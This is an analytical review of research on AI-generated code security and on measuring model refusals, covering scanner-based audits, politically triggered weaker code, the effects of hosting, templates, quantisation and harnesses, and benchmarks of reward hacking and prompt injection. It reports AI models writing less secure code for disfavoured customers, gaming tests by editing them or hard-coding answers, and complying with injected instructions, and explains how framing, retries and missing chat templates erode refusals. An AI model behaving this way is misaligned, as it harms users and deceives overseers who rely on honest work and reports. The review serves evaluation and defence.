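In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited three techniques for making models write safer code, comparing them on the same programs. SVEN steers a model with a trained prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes it, and PromSec repairs code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds nothing or it reaches a limit on attempts. The tasks were in Python and had tests for both function and security. All percentages below are shares of the outputs the team expected.

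| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judges it secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Doesn't run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Runs but fails a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Secure and functional by the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |

SVEN and SafeCoder returned nothing for the remaining 21% and 27%.

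Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times, which is CodeQL's figure divided by the one in the last row. That ratio exaggerates the analysers' errors about security, because the last row also requires the code to work, and a broken program may contain no vulnerability. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's outputs, so at least 58.5% were broken programs that it did not flag. At least another 25.2% ran and passed CodeQL but failed a test. Since the tests mix functional and security checks, these totals don't show how many of those programs an attacker could exploit.

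A second experiment shows more clearly the danger of relying on the CodeQL scanner alone. The team reversed the security advice in the comments that the models received. PromSec's CodeQL score rose slightly, to 99.4%, while its secure-and-functional rate fell from 13.3% to 3.1%.

The paper also gives a "consensus" rate for code that passes every analyser and the tests. SafeCoder's consensus rate is 10.2%, but its rate for the tests alone is 3.0%. These figures can't both be right, because code must pass the tests to count towards the consensus rate. The consensus figures for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts, so the team may have counted those verdicts by mistake. The unit-test figures are safer to use.

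Tessa and colleagues infer that the security techniques break code. Their comparison can't show this because it includes no unmodified models on the same tasks. The underlying models were also weak. On HumanEval, one of SVEN's models solved 14.0% of tasks on the first attempt without the technique and 11.7% with it. The low rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but counting broken code as secure is a problem for any model.

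### Why the ranking depends on the denominator

Let *F* be the share of tasks for which a model's code works, and *S* the share of that code that is secure. The secure-and-functional rate is *F* × *S*. In a hypothetical comparison, model A solves many more tasks than model B, but a larger share of model B's working code is secure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (*F*) | 90% | 50% |
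| Working code that is secure (*S*) | 50% | 70% |
| Secure and functional, out of all tasks | 45% | 35% |
| Working but insecure, out of all tasks | 45% | 15% |

If each task is given to a model only once, A produces more programs that both work and are secure. B is the more secure choice for a company that discards code that fails its functional tests and ships the rest, since 30% of the shipped code will have security flaws, compared with half from A. However, if failures are random, the company will need two attempts on average to get working code from B, compared with 1.1 from A.

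Using only a scanner favours B much more. Suppose the scanner catches every flaw in working code but finds nothing wrong in 95% of broken programs. A then passes 45 + 9.5 = 54.5% of the time and B passes 35 + 47.5 = 82.5%, mostly because so many of B's programs are broken.

This matters for coding models because code training mainly aims to raise *F*. If it raised the share of tasks model B solved from 50% to 80% and left *S* unchanged, the secure-and-functional rate would rise from 35% to 56%, even though working programs would be no more likely to be secure. The number of working programs with a security flaw would also rise, from 15 to 24 per 100 tasks. Auditors comparing coding models with general ones therefore need to publish *F* and *S* separately.

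### Coding models and general models

The most direct comparison is in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Coding-specialised models chose a secure solution in 51% of tasks on average, and general models in 52%. Veracode judged the code with its own commercial scanner, and it sells application security, so it benefits when AI-written code looks risky. That interest is a reason to be careful with the overall failure rate, but less so with the one-point gap, which doesn't help Veracode sell its products.

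Each of the 80 tasks is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what belongs there. The tasks cover four flaws in four programming languages, with five functions for each combination. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode checked that the code compiled and then scanned it, but did not test whether it did what the comment described, so its pass rate is neither *S* nor the secure-and-functional rate.

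Pass rates varied widely among the four flaws. Across all the models, the average was 87% for avoiding weak encryption and 83% for avoiding SQL injection, where a visitor's text becomes a database command. It was only 15% for cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, and 12% for log injection, where a visitor can forge entries in a system's records. A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the last two would score 50%, which is very close to both group averages. Replacing log injection with a flaw that models avoid 85% of the time would raise the average by about 18 points.

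So the averages could be similar partly because most of the tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for every model. Some of the failures are also debatable, because whether text needs cleaning before it is logged depends on where it came from, and Veracode acknowledges that a model completing one function doesn't have that information.

The group averages also pool older models with newer ones. The 11 models in the summer 2026 round averaged 56%, with GPT-5.5 at 68% and six of the others between 50% and 53%. Across the full set, models that reason before answering averaged 56% and the rest 51%. If more of the general models are reasoning models, adjusting for that could easily turn the coding models' one-point deficit into a small lead.

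A second audit does put the coding models slightly ahead. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested 27 models and applications for the security firm IOActive, with 730 everyday requests in 27 programming languages. Automated detectors gave each program 0, 1 or 2 points. If we classify the 23 models tested without a coding application as coding or general by their names, the eight coding models average 59.2% of the available points and the 15 general models 57.0%. All eight coding models are open-weight. The only two open-weight general models, from Mistral and Meta, also average about 57%.

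But the ranking is odd. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 scored 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring doesn't test whether the code works, so weaker models may rank higher because they write shorter or unfinished programs, which give the detectors less to find. The detectors may also miss many flaws. They rated all the code in the memory-safety category secure, whereas an earlier study cited in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found vulnerabilities in more than 62% of C programs written by nine models. The two studies used different tasks, but a perfect score in that category is hard to believe.

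#### Before and after instruction tuning

*From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows how much coding models differ from one another. It tested only open-weight coding models, so it can't show whether general models do better. Each model completed 17 Python scenarios, 25 times each, from *Asleep at the Keyboard*, an early benchmark of flaws in GitHub Copilot's code. The table gives the share of syntactically valid completions in which CodeQL found the flaw that the scenario was designed to elicit.

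| Coding model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 28.2% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 20.9% | 16.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Code Llama 70B | 27.5% | 37.4% |

Four of the six instruction-tuned models wrote fewer vulnerable completions than their base models, and for three of them the rate fell by more than half. These differences far exceed the one or two points between coding and general models in the other audits. The rate rose for Code Llama 70B, but the Python variant its assistant was built on was already at 30.4%. Vendors' choices after pretraining therefore seem to affect code security as well as refusals, although Vallez and colleagues didn't check whether the completions worked.

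With only 17 scenarios, always failing one adds almost 6 points to a model's rate. The gap between the newer Qwen3-Coder's 18.2% and Qwen2.5-Coder's 11.5% is therefore equivalent to about one scenario. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios as English instructions, each in 11 wordings, the newer model was again worse, at 27% compared with 18%. Chance variation between completions is thus unlikely to explain the gap, but both results depend on the same 17 problems.

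As in Veracode's tests, results varied by type of flaw. All seven instruction-tuned models that Vallez and colleagues scored in detail did almost perfectly on three SQL injection scenarios and badly on one about restricting which files a user can access. Vendors may have dealt with the best-known flaw but not others.

### Temperature and security instructions

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made little difference in Flood's tests. He ran 20 models at five temperatures, and the largest change in any model's score was about 3 points (3.2 in his summary, 3.4 in his introduction). With 730 prompts, a single score has a margin of error of about ±3 points. The margin is narrower for comparisons between temperatures because he used the same prompts at each one, but the largest of so many differences could still be mostly noise.

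Asking for secure code had a larger effect, but it sometimes made results worse. Flood tested nine models with six levels of instruction, ranging from no mention of security, to the phrase "write secure code", to worked examples, to a request that the model review its own output. According to his summary, Anthropic's models gained 5.4 to 6.8 points, while OpenAI's gained only 0.2 to 1.2. Four of the five open-weight models he ran locally lost 1.0 to 6.7 points.

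He reports in his introduction that OpenAI's models gained 3.5 points when the prompt included worked examples, but only 0.6 when it also asked for a self-review, so the size of the benefit isn't settled. The losses could have occurred because long instructions distract smaller models, or because the instructions made those models write more complete programs, which gave the detectors more to flag.

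Pointing a model to a particular problem in the code, as a security scanner's report does, may work better than a general request for security. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), prompts that included a scanner's output reduced the severity of vulnerabilities most consistently. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere both had their best scores with such a prompt.

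### Whether the customer's politics changes the code

Telling the model who the customer is can also affect the code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a general open-weight model, wrote less secure code for groups that the Chinese government disfavours. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The company tried 121 combinations and repeated every prompt five times.

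A language-model judge found vulnerabilities in 19% of programs when the prompt named no customer and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". However, the second prompt added both an industrial control system and Tibet, and the published figures include no industrial control system in a politically neutral place, so the two effects can't be separated.

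If the 27.2% comes from a single combination, it is based on 250 responses. If those responses are independent, the 8.2-point increase has a margin of error of about ±7 points, and chance alone would produce one or two increases that large among 120 combinations. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't publish the tests. The judge correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of 85 responses that a person also scored. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge could see who the code was for, and this knowledge might have influenced its verdicts.

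In *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, the forum user gersonkroiz tried to replicate CrowdStrike's result with two of the triggers and a control. Neither a five-point severity scale nor yes-or-no questions about particular flaws showed a noticeable difference. But the test had only 100 responses per trigger, five for each of 20 tasks. In a test that small, an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported would fail to reach significance about seven times in ten, so the failed replication is weak evidence against the effect.

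#### A federal agency as the customer

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, ran a broader test in May 2026. *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, with and without a US federal agency as the customer. Naming the agency raised the vulnerability scores of Qwen3-Coder by 130%, MiniMax M2.5 by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro by 5% (also reported in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*). Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

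Qwen3-Coder, the only one of the five models with "Coder" in its name, had by far the largest increase. But one model from one vendor is not enough evidence that coding models in general are more sensitive to the customer. The percentages are also relative to each model's starting score, so a small absolute change can produce a large percentage if that score was low.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that, because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs were scored for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 runs per model, spread over up to 27 triggers and several tasks. Refusals can also distort the comparison, since the tasks a model accepts for one customer may be harder or easier than those it accepts for another.

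The headline comparison is between code written for a federal agency and code written for no named customer. A model might write different code for any government or any named organisation, so the team would need to compare matched customers to separate this effect from politics. Booz Allen's design does include a Chinese government agency and harmless customers such as a football fan club, but its longer descriptions of users are less well matched. For instance, the American engineer works under strict security standards while the neutral engineer has no security guidance, so a difference in the code written for them may have nothing to do with nationality.

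Booz Allen acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, but it recommends that the US government ban Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. It also says it has invested in tools for evaluating such models, which gives it a commercial interest in the question.

#### Hirundo's test with working exploits

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a test of Qwen3-Coder with better-matched customers and a stricter check for flaws. His company, Hirundo, had the 30-billion-parameter model build the same web service for storing users' secrets 190 times for each customer, then attacked the running services with ready-made exploits from the BaxBench benchmark. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Services for a Hong Kong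 democracy group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets.

These are relative increases, not percentage points. With 190 services per customer, a 19% increase would be statistically significant only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's services were hackable. The two main results also use different measures of failure, which makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. In a smaller test, with 70 services per prompt and an instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's services were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers. All of these results come from a single programming task.

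BaxBench normally scores only programs that pass its full functional check. Hirundo instead counted every service that could sign users up and log them in, because the full check would have excluded most of what the model wrote. This keeps the sample large, but a developer would have had to repair many of the services with security flaws anyway.

Hirundo, which sells the remedy, altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps then disappeared. CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1's weights directly, without the filters of DeepSeek's own service. Luria still presents Hirundo's test as the first proof that the behaviour lies in the weights, on the grounds that Hirundo ran the model itself.

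Hirundo tested only Qwen3-Coder and its own altered copy of that model, so it had no Western model for comparison. CrowdStrike tested two Western open-weight models but published only how often they wrote vulnerable code without a trigger. Booz Allen's result for Claude is therefore the only published figure here for a Western model's code security with the same political trigger. A Western model might also write worse code for customers its vendor trained it to distrust. Both companies included the Islamic State among the customers in their tests, which would be one way to check.

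The closest independent evidence on Western models concerns users' demographics rather than politics. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the description of the user and scanned the resulting code with Bandit. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Bandit found 48 issues with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with each persona. Neither that model nor Gemini 2.5 showed a systematic pattern. However, nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's issues were low severity, so a difference in serious flaws could have gone unnoticed.

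CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek's political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general, a form of emergent misalignment, but it has no direct evidence for this. Such a habit could spread when one model is trained on another's answers. A smaller model, made by training Meta's existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed the same biases more strongly. The country of the vendor that trained the original weights therefore does not reliably indicate whether a model has this problem.

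## Testing weights, hosted services and coding agents

A tester can run a model's weights on their own computer, send requests to a company that hosts the model, or give tasks to an agent built on it. The weights, the hosted service and the agent can all go by the same name, but they may refuse requests at different rates.

Z.ai, the Chinese vendor of the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, while Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Partners who tested GLM-5.3 during those two weeks were therefore using a supervised service, while anyone who downloaded the weights afterward had a model with no controls around it. The model itself may also have changed if Z.ai used the delay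 for more training.

| | Local weights | Hosted service | Agent in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The tester writes it or leaves it out | The host may add its own | The harness supplies one, often long |
| Chat template | The tester's software applies it | The host applies it | The host or local software applies it |
| Numerical precision | The tester chooses | The host chooses and may not disclose it | Depends on where the model runs |
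| Outside filters | None unless the tester adds them | Common | The host's, if the model is hosted |
| Version | A fixed file | Can change without notice | Model and harness can both change |
| What the tester judges | Text | Text or an error message | Text and actions |

Version changes can affect studies that try to use the same model throughout. In *Code as a Weapon*, three of the five judges ran on a service that can replace a model without telling users. Young and Moody warn that anyone who repeats the work later should expect those judges to behave differently.

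### System prompts, templates and decoding

System prompts can change how models rank. In the MOCHA survey, the ranking changed when Zhou and colleagues used a system prompt telling models to reject malicious requests. A tester who compares a coding model inside a product with a general model run locally may therefore be comparing the product's instructions as well as the models.

Even a prompt that doesn't mention safety can affect scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested another Z.ai model in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that specified the answer format.

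A chat template uses markers to show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. Vendors normally use the same template throughout instruction and safety training. If a tester loads the weights and leaves out the template, the model receives bare text and may continue it, as a base model would. A low refusal rate could then be due to the tester's mistake. This mistake is particularly likely with coding models because developers often run them without a template on purpose, to finish half-written code.

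In Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tuning experiment, a general Qwen model gave misaligned answers more than twice as often to plain prompts as to prompts in its chat format. But they had fine-tuned the model on plain prompts and didn't measure refusals, so the result doesn't show how much omitting the chat template lowers refusals in an unmodified model.

Decoding settings, of which temperature is the main one, control how the model picks each token. As a simplification, suppose a model's first words settle whether it refuses, and let *d* be the log-odds that it opens with a refusal at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the chance of refusal is

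*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)).

When a prompt has *d* = 1, the model refuses 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. When *d* = −1, it refuses 27%, 12% and 38% of the time. If a collection contains equal numbers of both, the overall refusal rate is 50% at every temperature, although the rate for each prompt changes a good deal.

This may be why Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that decoding settings made little difference. For ten of the models available to them, they used a program to search for the settings that produced harmful answers most often, whether or not those answers came with warnings. The program varied the temperature, two limits on which tokens the model could choose, and a repetition penalty. After ten trials per model, it had found small increases or none. This makes it less likely that decoding settings explain the large differences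 between surveys. But ten trials are few for a search over four settings, and the test included no coding models and no models with more than 13 billion parameters.

Temperature matters more when someone can make repeated attempts. With *d* = 1, the model always refuses when randomness is switched off, but complies 27% of the time at temperature 1. Ten independent attempts at temperature 1 would therefore succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), summarising the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection attacks at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed less than 7% of the time. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the tester allowed.

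### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and an 8-bit number only 256, so most weights change slightly in the conversion. Hosts do this to cut costs, and people who run models at home often have to.

The formula above suggests that refusals with a small *d* would be most at risk. Suppose the rounding lowers *d* by 0.2 on every prompt. With the randomness off, a prompt with *d* = 0.1 changes from refusal to compliance, while one with *d* = 5 is still refused. The model would probably still refuse openly malicious requests, but it might comply with some borderline ones. The rounding could also raise *d* and produce extra refusals.

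CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. The matching scores rule out a badly broken set-up, but they don't measure refusals, which could change on borderline requests even if exam scores stay the same. Running the same malicious requests on the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2 would show whether their refusals differ.

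The same problem arises if a coding model and a general model run at different precision. A tester with one graphics card might run a small coding model at 16 bits but have to compress a large general model to 4 bits. The models would then differ in both size and precision, and either could cause a difference in refusals.

### Filters outside the model

Every downloaded copy of a model includes the effects of refusal training, which changes the weights, but not the host's filters. According to Help Net Security, vendors use both because no single safeguard withstands a determined attacker.

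Young and Moody came across a filter by accident while using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as one of their judges, through OpenRouter and a host called OpenInference. For 123 of the 6,675 prompts (1.84%), the host returned an error instead of the judge's label. The same prompts failed on every retry, while harmless text sent from the same account went through. Young and Moody conclude that the host's content policy blocked the prompts before the model could respond.

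Nearly all the blocked prompts came from AdvBench, where the host blocked 115 of 520 prompts (22.1%). The host blocked one of the 2,948 prompts in ASTRA, MalwareBench, RedCode and RMCBench, four collections made up almost entirely of requests for malicious code.

If gpt-oss-120b had been the model under test, the errors would have mattered a great deal. Let *b* be the share of prompts that the host blocks and *r* the model's refusal rate on the rest. If the tester counts errors as refusals, the measured rate is

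*R* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

If a model refused 60% of the AdvBench prompts it received, *R* would be 69%. A tester who left out the errors would report 60%, and one who counted them as compliance would report 47%. Leaving them out seems best for measuring the model, but it removes the prompts the filter rated most objectionable, which the model might have refused too.

This filter could also create a gap in refusal rates between KNOWLEDGE and CODE prompts. A model that refused nothing would appear to refuse 22% of AdvBench, which is mostly KNOWLEDGE prompts, and almost none of the malicious-code collections. Young and Moody's unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models takes its KNOWLEDGE prompts from AdvBench, so its readers will need to know which hosts were used and how errors were counted.

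In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan and colleagues counted the effects of filters as model behaviour. Some of Google's older models stopped partway through a harmful answer and added a stock apology. OpenAI's models returned error messages about flagged requests, mostly requests for biased code. The team suspected that separate systems produced these responses but evaluated each service as a whole, so it classed the responses as harmless.

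Testing hosted models with any filters in place is reasonable for a developer who will use the same service. It makes the survey less useful for comparing training methods, because a closed model's results include the effect of its filter, while an open-weight model's results depend on whatever its host provides. The survey accessed all 70 models through OpenRouter, so some of the open-weight ones may have had filters as well.

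Vendors can help testers separate a model's behavior from the effect of a hosted service's filters. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they gave each other special access with relaxed filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse than OpenAI's o3 or the Claude models. Both companies cautioned that the tests don't accurately reflect how their commercial products behave, as one would expect with relaxed filters.

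In one assessment, CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outside safeguards off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores, and their safety with the safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no outside filter for both sets of tests, and notes that results through Z.ai's own service might differ. CAISI therefore compared the safety of two American hosted services with that of a Chinese model's weights alone. It could find out how much of the difference comes from training by running the malicious requests on the American models with their outside safeguards off, as it did for the capability tests.

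### From chat to agent

Every extra turn in a harness gives a model another chance to go wrong or to stop, and chat tests miss this. In its safety evaluation of GPT-5.2-Codex, a closed coding model, OpenAI published the usual results for harmful requests in conversation but said it didn't believe they reflected the real-world risk of a model meant for coding.

In RedCode, a 2024 agent test, agents refused risky actions on the operating system more often than they refused to run code with technical flaws. A plausible reason is that deleting system files looks like the harmful requests in safety training, while a faulty program looks like ordinary work. The models tested are long out of date, but the distinction still matters to anyone who lets an agent run code unattended.

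In a more direct comparison in 2025, the JAWS-Bench team tested models on their own and inside an agent harness. Attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often with the harness. The team attributes this to models often refusing at first, then reversing themselves during later planning or tool use. This would be hard to detect in a chat test, which ends with the first response.

A ratio of 1.6 can't apply to every model. It would raise a success rate from 40% to 64%, but a rate of 70% can't rise by more than a factor of about 1.4. A harness could narrow the gap between a strict model and a permissive one, because the permissive model has less room to get worse. Even if general models refused more than coding models in chat, the two might behave similarly as agents.

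#### GLM-5.2 in two evaluations

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, seem to conflict on how often it refuses. CAISI gave it 30 single-message requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks, and it refused most of them. Even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), it complied with only a small share of the requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

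CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits for known flaws in browser software, with up to 300 turns for each. The model refused none of them. This is limited evidence that it never refuses such work, because a model that refused 26% of similar tasks would still refuse none of ten about one time in twenty.

The contrast between the two tests looks like an effect of the harness, but the wording changed as well. The chat requests stated a malicious purpose, and the agent tasks came from a capability benchmark that doesn't. CAISI's own reading is that the safeguards fail when the framing isn't openly malicious. To separate the two explanations, CAISI would need to put the malicious requests to the agent and the neutral tasks to the chat model:

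| | Openly malicious purpose | No stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | Mostly refused | Not in CAISI's assessment |
| Agent with tools | Not in CAISI's assessment | 0 of 10 refused |

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. This matches CAISI's agent result but not its chat result. It also doesn't match CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones.

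CAISI and SaferAI could both be right about GLM-5.2, because the same weights can refuse most malicious requests on one set of tasks and none on another. A ranking that tested one model on CAISI's chat requests and another on SaferAI's tasks would therefore be meaningless.

### Reward hacking and the Gray Swan tracker

Agents can behave unsafely without receiving a harmful request. One example is reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests that check its code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built the *EvilGenie* benchmark for reward hacking from ordinary programming problems, in a setting where agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or alter the test files. They ran many of the models in the same basic harness, which keeps differences between harnesses from being mistaken for differences between models.

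In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. According to iAfrica, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models did even worse, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* points out. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

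The launch announcement from Gray Swan (2026) gives slightly different figures, with the lowest rates at 0.7% to 9.5%, and lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker may have changed around the launch, so the exact order at the top isn't very informative. A single failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated runs, which add little information if a model tends to treat a scenario the same way each time. With 25 independent scenarios, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±20 points. Grok and Gemini Flash are clearly worse than the leaders, but the figures can't show which of the two is worse.

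Closed models have a clearer lead in the tracker's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models slightly more often. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

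Google therefore has the best reported results on one test and the worst on the other, though with different models. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple division into safe closed models and unsafe open ones, or with a single level of safety for each vendor. The comparison also can't separate the effect of open release from the effect of who trained the model, because the open-weight models named come from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, while the closed ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, and adding those would give the tracker vendors with both open and closed models.

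Gray Swan states that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also has models in the tracker, which is a potential conflict of interest. Nemotron's poor prompt-injection result is not evidence of whether those 12 benchmarks are fair, because the announcement lists prompt injection separately from them.

### What a default refusal rate means when users can remove it

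Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or find a copy that no longer refuses, such as the refusal-ablated copies of Gemma and Qwen described earlier. Researchers and vendors therefore disagree about how much the original weights' refusal rate matters.

One argument for measuring a model's default alignment is that most people don't modify the model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model is reasonably aligned by default, iAfrica reports. Such a company isn't trying to misuse the model, but it may have no external filters, so it depends on the vendor's safety training when an employee makes a malicious request or an attacker gains access to the agent.

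The opposing argument is that the people who most want to do harm are the most likely to remove the safeguards. Weedon (2025) writes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI gave up the ability to enforce safeguards, or to revoke access if harm emerged, when it released gpt-oss under a permissive licence. CAISI takes a middle position by publishing default results but calling them a lower bound, since they show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

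How much the default rate protects the public depends on how many would-be attackers use modified copies. Let *a* be the share of malicious requests that go to a copy without safeguards and *r* the refusal rate of the original. The share of malicious requests that meet a refusal is

(1 − *a*)*r*.

With *r* = 90%, that is 81% if *a* is 10%, but only 18% if *a* is 80%. Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. It is probably low for curious teenagers and jealous spouses, and high for organised criminals, who may cause most of the damage. Because copies without refusals are public, an attacker also no longer needs the skill to make one.

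OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, estimates how dangerous the weights could become, rather than testing refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The cybersecurity training used reinforcement learning on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models were less capable than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities but didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cites these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

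OpenAI's study measures what a determined attacker could achieve, while a refusal rate measures what an ordinary user would get. A weak model that refuses nothing can therefore do better on OpenAI's test than a powerful one that refuses every malicious request. This worst-case test is the better guide for a vendor deciding whether to publish weights. It is little help to a company choosing between a coding model and a general one for its programmers, because the company won't be training either model to carry out attacks.

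For some tasks, the two kinds of test produce similar results. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, so removing its safeguards could hardly make it comply more often. The results then depend on its skill, which CAISI placed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. Further training might raise that skill, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, but CAISI's assessment didn't include such training.

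Worst-case results also go out of date, unlike default refusal rates for a fixed set of weights. OpenAI's estimate depends on the training methods and computing power its researchers used in 2025. Anyone with better methods can start again from the same gpt-oss weights, which OpenAI can no longer withdraw.
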